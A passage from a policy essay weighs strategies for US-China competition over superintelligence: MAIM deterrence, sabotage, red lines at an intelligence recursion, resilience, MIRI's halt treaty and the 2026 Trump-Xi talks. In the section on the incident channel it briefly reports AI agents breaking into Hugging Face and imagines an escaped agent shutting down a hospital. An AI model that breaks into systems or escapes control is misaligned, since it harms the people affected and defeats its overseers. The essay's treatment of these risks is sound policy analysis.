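The leader's expected payoff from racing falls below zero once q exceeds two-thirds. If the leader could instead sign an agreement worth 40 to it, perhaps one that allowed a slower, supervised project, it would give up the race once q exceeded 40%. So a threat too weak to stop the leader on its own may still be strong enough to make it accept a reasonable deal.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat would be useful even against a leader determined to continue. The leader would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less alarming methods than a full intelligence recursion. If it also refused every request for openness, its rivals would have a much better idea of what it intended.

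Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider MAIM as an alternative to racing, because mutual deterrence slows both sides down. But they warn that better surveillance may make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, a rival could threaten only missile strikes, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. This is a serious weakness in MAIM, because the leader would have the best AI for defending itself just when the rival most needed its threat to work.

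### Could the rival tell when to act?

AI improves in small steps, so a rival may never see an event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem": if no single step justifies an attack, the leader can take them all. The rival might also misjudge what a new model could do, or fail to notice a project in a hidden data centre. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states seeing each other's progress, which is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

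David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, tested MAIM against the usual conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes a red line as a clearly communicated limit that triggers a state's response when another state crosses it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the start of an intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary.

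They also think a somewhat vague line can work. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is obvious when it happens, while a recursion takes place inside a company's computers. It may also have no clear beginning. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, so the shift to fully autonomous research could be gradual.

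Poor information would also produce false alarms. Suppose a rival sees a 5% chance that the leader will start a secret recursion in a given year. Its spies would detect 90% of real recursions, but would also report one by mistake in 10% of the years without one. If they raise the alarm, the chance that it is real is

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 32%.

About two in three alarms would be false. If inspectors cut false alarms to 1% of the years without a recursion, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 83%. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's case for openness, but it also means MAIM would be most dangerous in its early years, before states had let any inspectors in.

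### Would readiness to strike cause panic?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", as Mazarr recalls, and feared this would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could leave a state unaware that its opponent had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

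Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. In their view, rational states that have not agreed to cooperate will escalate whether or not they know about MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Hendrycks and Khoja think discussing red lines and responding in steps would make mistakes less likely.

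They are partly right, because a rival can hack a project without endorsing any doctrine, and the two countries in Root's simplest game sabotage each other without one. But under MAIM, states would also leave their projects exposed, which makes it easier for a frightened government to act on a false alarm.

### Strategies that rely on resilience

In February 2026 Mazarr proposed nearly the opposite, which he calls *Resilient Equilibrium*. The United States and China would begin by formally pledging not to attack each other's AI development. Each would improve its intelligence about the other's progress and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, they would make themselves hard to hurt by dispersing and defending their data centres and preparing hospitals, power grids and other services for AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

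Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM depends instead on a constant readiness to strike first. His plan leaves only a small role for sharing. The two countries might coordinate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons.

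In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI, however its development unfolds, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States could do this alone, so the strategy doesn't require promises from a rival or any sharing of benefits.

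Resilience makes an attack less attractive, but it also weakens the rival's bargaining position. In the earlier model of the rival's choice, suppose an attack does the rival 20 points of harm and the leader's defences cut its chance of success to one in five. The rival then attacks only if waiting is worth less than −100. Since −100 is the value of certain domination or certain catastrophe, the rival would wait whatever the leader did, and the leader could stop sharing and take greater risks without provoking an attack. This matters less if power shifts as slowly as Mazarr expects, because the rival would have time to keep up. In a fast recursion, resilience might prevent an attack but leave the rival at the leader's mercy.

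### Agreeing on terms before deployment

The two states could also let development continue but settle, before a superintelligence exists, how anyone may use it. They might agree that nobody will deploy one until both states accept the evidence that it is safe, and then only for certain purposes. Medicine and clean energy should cause little dispute. Research in basic physics would be harder to agree on, because it could lead to new weapons as well as new sources of energy.

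Without such an agreement, a rival that expected the leader to succeed could only accept the result or threaten to prevent it. Great powers have sometimes accepted a large loss of power peacefully, as when Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power and when the Soviet Union broke up without a major war. But few governments would plan on doing the same, and threats can lead to a war that neither side wants. An agreement before deployment may be the least bad of the three choices, though it is hard to negotiate and verify.

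If the leader broke this agreement, the rival would again have to choose between accepting the result and making threats, with less time to decide. The terms, like a veto, would also have to cover the leader's use of the system inside its own project.

### Halting first

MIRI's draft treaty would stop the race before anyone negotiated over how to build a superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any smaller run above 10²² operations. The coalition would also ban research into more efficient training, because at recent rates of progress the computing power needed to reach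 a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems. The treaty might then give way to a globally monitored project, much like the supervised recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine.

People could keep using today's AI in the meantime, and members would share some of the benefits. MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's supervised computing power for useful applications, and having richer members help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members, and might not be able to sell them AI services either.

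Under the treaty Scher and colleagues set out, a government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The accuser could then ask for an inspection, but the treaty's executive council would have to approve the request by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. The same rule would probably let either country block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

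As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions". Any member with credible evidence that another state was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage that state's project, seize its chips or attack its data centres without first getting the council's permission. The member taking action would have to explain its purpose publicly, make no attempt to take territory or change the government, and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

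In a serious dispute between the United States and China, the treaty would therefore rely on much the same threat as MAIM. Scher and colleagues accept this, and think writing the threat down makes it clearer and harder to abuse. Abecassis, who criticised MAIM's red line, helped to write the treaty. The treaty's limit on training operations is much easier to define than that red line, the start of a recursion.

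If a state openly broke the treaty, the other members might have very little time to act. The treaty leaves existing chips in place so that people can go on using AI, so the state could restart training at once. A secret site with 10,000 H100 chips would need about three days to reach the treaty's training limit, but a state openly using a million would reach it in about 42 minutes. In the five days allowed for answering a complaint, that state could do more than 170 times the limit. Scher and colleagues note that if states instead dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

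A member could also leave legally by giving a year's notice. It would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips before leaving, and other states could still attack it if it later tried to build a superintelligence.

### What happens if one side breaks the deal?

| Strategy | What the states agree to | Role of sharing | If one side breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Red lines, and perhaps inspections | None at first, though the threat may persuade the leader to offer it | Rivals sabotage its project in increasingly serious steps |
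| Resilient Equilibrium | Not to attack each other's AI projects | Cooperation against shared dangers | The victim of an attack survives and retaliates |
| Rideout | Nothing | None needed | There is no deal to break, and each side relies on its own defences |
| Terms before deployment | Safety conditions and permitted uses | Uses that benefit both sides | The rival gives in or threatens the leader |
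| Halt | No large training runs or research that would replace them | Members get supervised computing power and safe AI | Members impose sanctions, then use sabotage or force |

The advantage of sabotage over the other penalties is that a rival can use it without anyone's permission. Sanctions on the United States would need the support of many countries that trade with it, and a council on which it had a veto could not punish it.

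But sabotage is a poor way to enforce the smaller promises in an agreement. If the leader made a payment three months late, or ran a 2% risk of losing control of its AI after promising to keep it to 1%, few governments would attack a nuclear-armed state in response. The rival would need milder penalties for such cases, such as restarting research it had agreed to stop or claiming part of a deposit.

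Some arrangements could let a rival stop the leading project with less danger than hacking or bombing it, although the risks of mistakes and blackmail would remain. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving their use. They also suggest placing data centres in third countries, as in the deposits described earlier.

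A leader would be unlikely to accept a shutdown switch unless it feared something worse, so it might take the threat of sabotage to persuade it. That threat would weaken as the leader's defences improved, so the rival should insist that the leader install the switches, or move its chips abroad, at the start of the agreement.

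## Are the United States, China and other states willing to agree?

The United States and China are a long way from installing shutdown switches or moving chips abroad. In 2026 they agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither has publicly offered to share the gains from superintelligence with the other, or to keep the risk of building it below any particular level.

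### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. At their first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. Officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it.

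Xi visited Washington a few days later. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both this text and the Chinese government's version, which is almost the same but calls the technology AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the dialogue's title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over systems vastly more capable than people.

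Neither government has defined an incident. Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, much as OpenAI's agents broke into the American platform Hugging Face this year. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

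A working communication channel between the United States and China could keep an accident from starting a conflict. If an American AI agent escaped and shut down a Chinese hospital, China might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning from the United States could stop China from retaliating. But Chinese officials would have to believe the warning, and the United States might keep quiet to avoid admitting that one of its projects was unsafe.

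Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In his Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next cover a related topic, what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging test methods would give the two sides a common basis for setting a limit on risk, but it would not oblige anyone to hold back a model that failed. The governments scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November.

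### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions AI makes. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

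VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. China's foreign ministry wrote only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the American government has not explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might have to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding seems to cover more decisions, but its meaning is less clear.

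Even a strict version would do little to ease a rival's fear of domination. It could stop a machine from starting a war by mistake, but a government could still use superintelligence to subdue another country with people approving each step.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details or timetable (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety rules. But he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). A strict limit on risk could delay the leading companies for years, so he might well reject it.

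| Part of a possible bargain | What the two governments have agreed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing benefits | To exchange views on the benefits of AI | Any payment, access or technology |
| Limiting risk | To work on "joint guardrails", by Trump's account | A threshold, and a duty to stop when a project exceeds it |
| Restraint | To keep humans involved in military decisions, by Bessent's account | A promise not to use AI to dominate the other |
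| Verification | A channel for reporting incidents | Inspections, or a clear duty to report |
| Leaving AI projects alone | Nothing in public | A pledge not to sabotage them |

### Why neither side wants to stop competing

Trump said after the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, in remarks quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most of the estimates described earlier. Bessent argues that staying ahead makes the country safer, because American companies can then provide the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models.

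Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. He suspects that the modest results of the September summit may be near the most that current relations between the two countries allow.

In Stafford and Trager's worked example, a deal held only when the gap between the two sides was neither too small nor too large. If American officials overestimate their lead and Chinese officials underestimate it, both could refuse a deal that would suit them given the actual gap. The incident channel will not correct these misjudgments, because it does not require either government to reveal how capable its best models are.

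The two presidents also describe the competition differently. According to Financial Express' *US-China talks*, Xi said at the White House that it is a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, rather than one with winners and losers. Trump believes that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believed that would have little reason to share control with a rival, although he might still pay the rival to leave the project alone.

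### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has often changed the rules. In April 2025 Trump's government blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it reversed that decision in July. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

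In November 2026, the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own supply. If he is right, China may place little value on benefits that the United States can cut off, even when they are better than what it can make at home. China might respond the same way to an offer of access to American models.

According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the Commerce Department tightened its rules again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The United States is now restricting even rented computing power, although it is one of the easiest benefits to withdraw.

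Trump has left open a smaller concession, suggesting that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Like older AI models, these chips would be useful to China but give it little protection against a rival that had moved much further ahead in AI.

### The quarrel over copying

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of taking the technology without permission. In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). OpenAI had already complained in early 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

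This dispute makes sharing harder. American officials may see any wider access as another chance to copy American models, and China has less reason to pay or make concessions for access if its companies can already learn from those models without a deal.

China also restricts exports. In 2020 it began requiring companies to get a licence to export some AI technologies, such as personalised recommendation algorithms. In 2025 it put export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, in response to American tariffs, CBS News reports. An agreement to share technology in both directions would therefore have to overcome controls in both countries.

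### How Beijing describes the danger

Chinese officials usually mention safety and shared benefits together. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States should guard against risks and discuss global rules, so that AI would promote "common prosperity" and "common security" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). This resembles the two halves of the proposed bargain, but Wang named no specific benefit or limit.

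The American and Chinese governments have both been suspicious of calls to slow down AI development. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. He thought this would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media called his warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Both governments have since softened their language.

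Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports a more specific reason for Chinese caution. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. Such a deal would ease China's fear of an accident but not its fear of domination.

The same article calls three-way nuclear arms talks neither fair nor realistic, because China's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Chinese negotiators could make a similar objection to AI limits that kept their country in second place. They might accept a limit on risk more readily if it came with chips, or if it applied only to the most advanced project.

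Some Chinese scholars are more hopeful. A centre at Fudan University (2026) thinks the May summit made dialogue on AI more practical, and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

None of these statements shows whether Chinese leaders expect an American superintelligence to threaten China's survival. Their repeated calls for human control suggest that they take accidents seriously. But officials who feared American domination might not say so publicly, since that would mean admitting that China was losing.

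### What the two powers offer everyone else

China presents itself as the country more willing to share AI with the developing world. In its *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), it promised help with infrastructure and skills, including ten training programmes by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which officials tentatively planned to base in Shanghai. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so users abroad can keep them even if relations with China worsen.

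The United States mainly offers to sell its AI to other countries. In his order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (July 2025), Trump told the Commerce Department to support packages of American chips, models and software for foreign buyers, with help from government financing. One stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Buyers may get better technology than China can offer, but they must pay for it, and the United States can stop supplying chips or online services.

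The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, as its foreign ministry repeated after the September summit (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Kratsios accepts talks with China but said they must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. These positions allow a deal between the two powers but not the multilateral supervision that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine.

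In November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, and threatened penalties for those that tried. A ban would conflict with exporting complete AI systems, which often need local data centres. It would also make it difficult to place chips in neutral countries as a deposit.

### What other countries want

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened a global dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026 by calling for common baselines for the most advanced systems and shared methods of evaluating their risks. He argued that incompatible national rules raise costs and protect nobody. Shared methods would help with an agreement on risk, but the countries that adopted them could not make an American or Chinese company stop work on a system.

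Wiaterek and Snoeij write that many developing countries want control over the AI they use and industries of their own, as well as access to someone else's models. They argue that benefit-sharing is on course to reinforce the power of the United States and China, much as foreign aid can serve the donor's interests. Recipients also have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and few other countries can offer an alternative.

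Their criticism applies especially to a bargain meant to prevent sabotage. Such a deal would reward countries for leaving the project alone, so the largest share would go to those most able to attack it. A poor country with no means of disrupting an American data centre might get nothing.

Countries other than the United States and China have some bargaining power. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its large market, OpenAI's second largest when they wrote in 2025, to demand both advanced models and help building its own. Countries that both powers trusted could also offer to host inspectors or hardware. Other countries would have more bargaining power if they negotiated together, but those that already depend on American chips or Chinese models might be reluctant to offend their supplier.

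### Who in the United States could keep the promise?

The American government could not simply give other states a share of superintelligence, because private companies own the models and would earn the profits. It could tax those profits, but Congress would have to pass the tax and agree to send some of the money abroad. It could also buy shares in the companies or make sharing the benefits a condition of government contracts. Seizing a model would be much harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

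Trump's deal on H200 sales shows that the US government can sometimes get a share of companies' revenue without a new tax, by making payment a condition of permission to export. But that money goes to the United States, and taking money from companies to pay China would be far less popular.

Companies may accept a limit on risk more readily than a duty to share their profits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined Amodei this autumn in calling for stricter regulation of advanced AI. A rule that slowed every company equally would protect each from being overtaken by a less careful competitor. Giving a rival state access to their models, however, would help foreign competitors, and investors would probably object.

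Congress could make it easier to limit AI's risks but harder to share its benefits. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised China. Some Democrats want to go much further than Trump on safety. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But those who support a pause may still oppose sending China chips or money, and a treaty that included both would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

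Later governments could also reverse course, as Congress did when it cut off atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946. US policy on AI has already changed within months. In January 2025 Biden's government issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. In May, two days before companies were due to start complying, Trump's government announced that it would scrap the rule.

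In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump's term ends in January 2029, so China would have to judge whether the next president would keep honoring his agreement, perhaps just as the American project was becoming too strong to stop.
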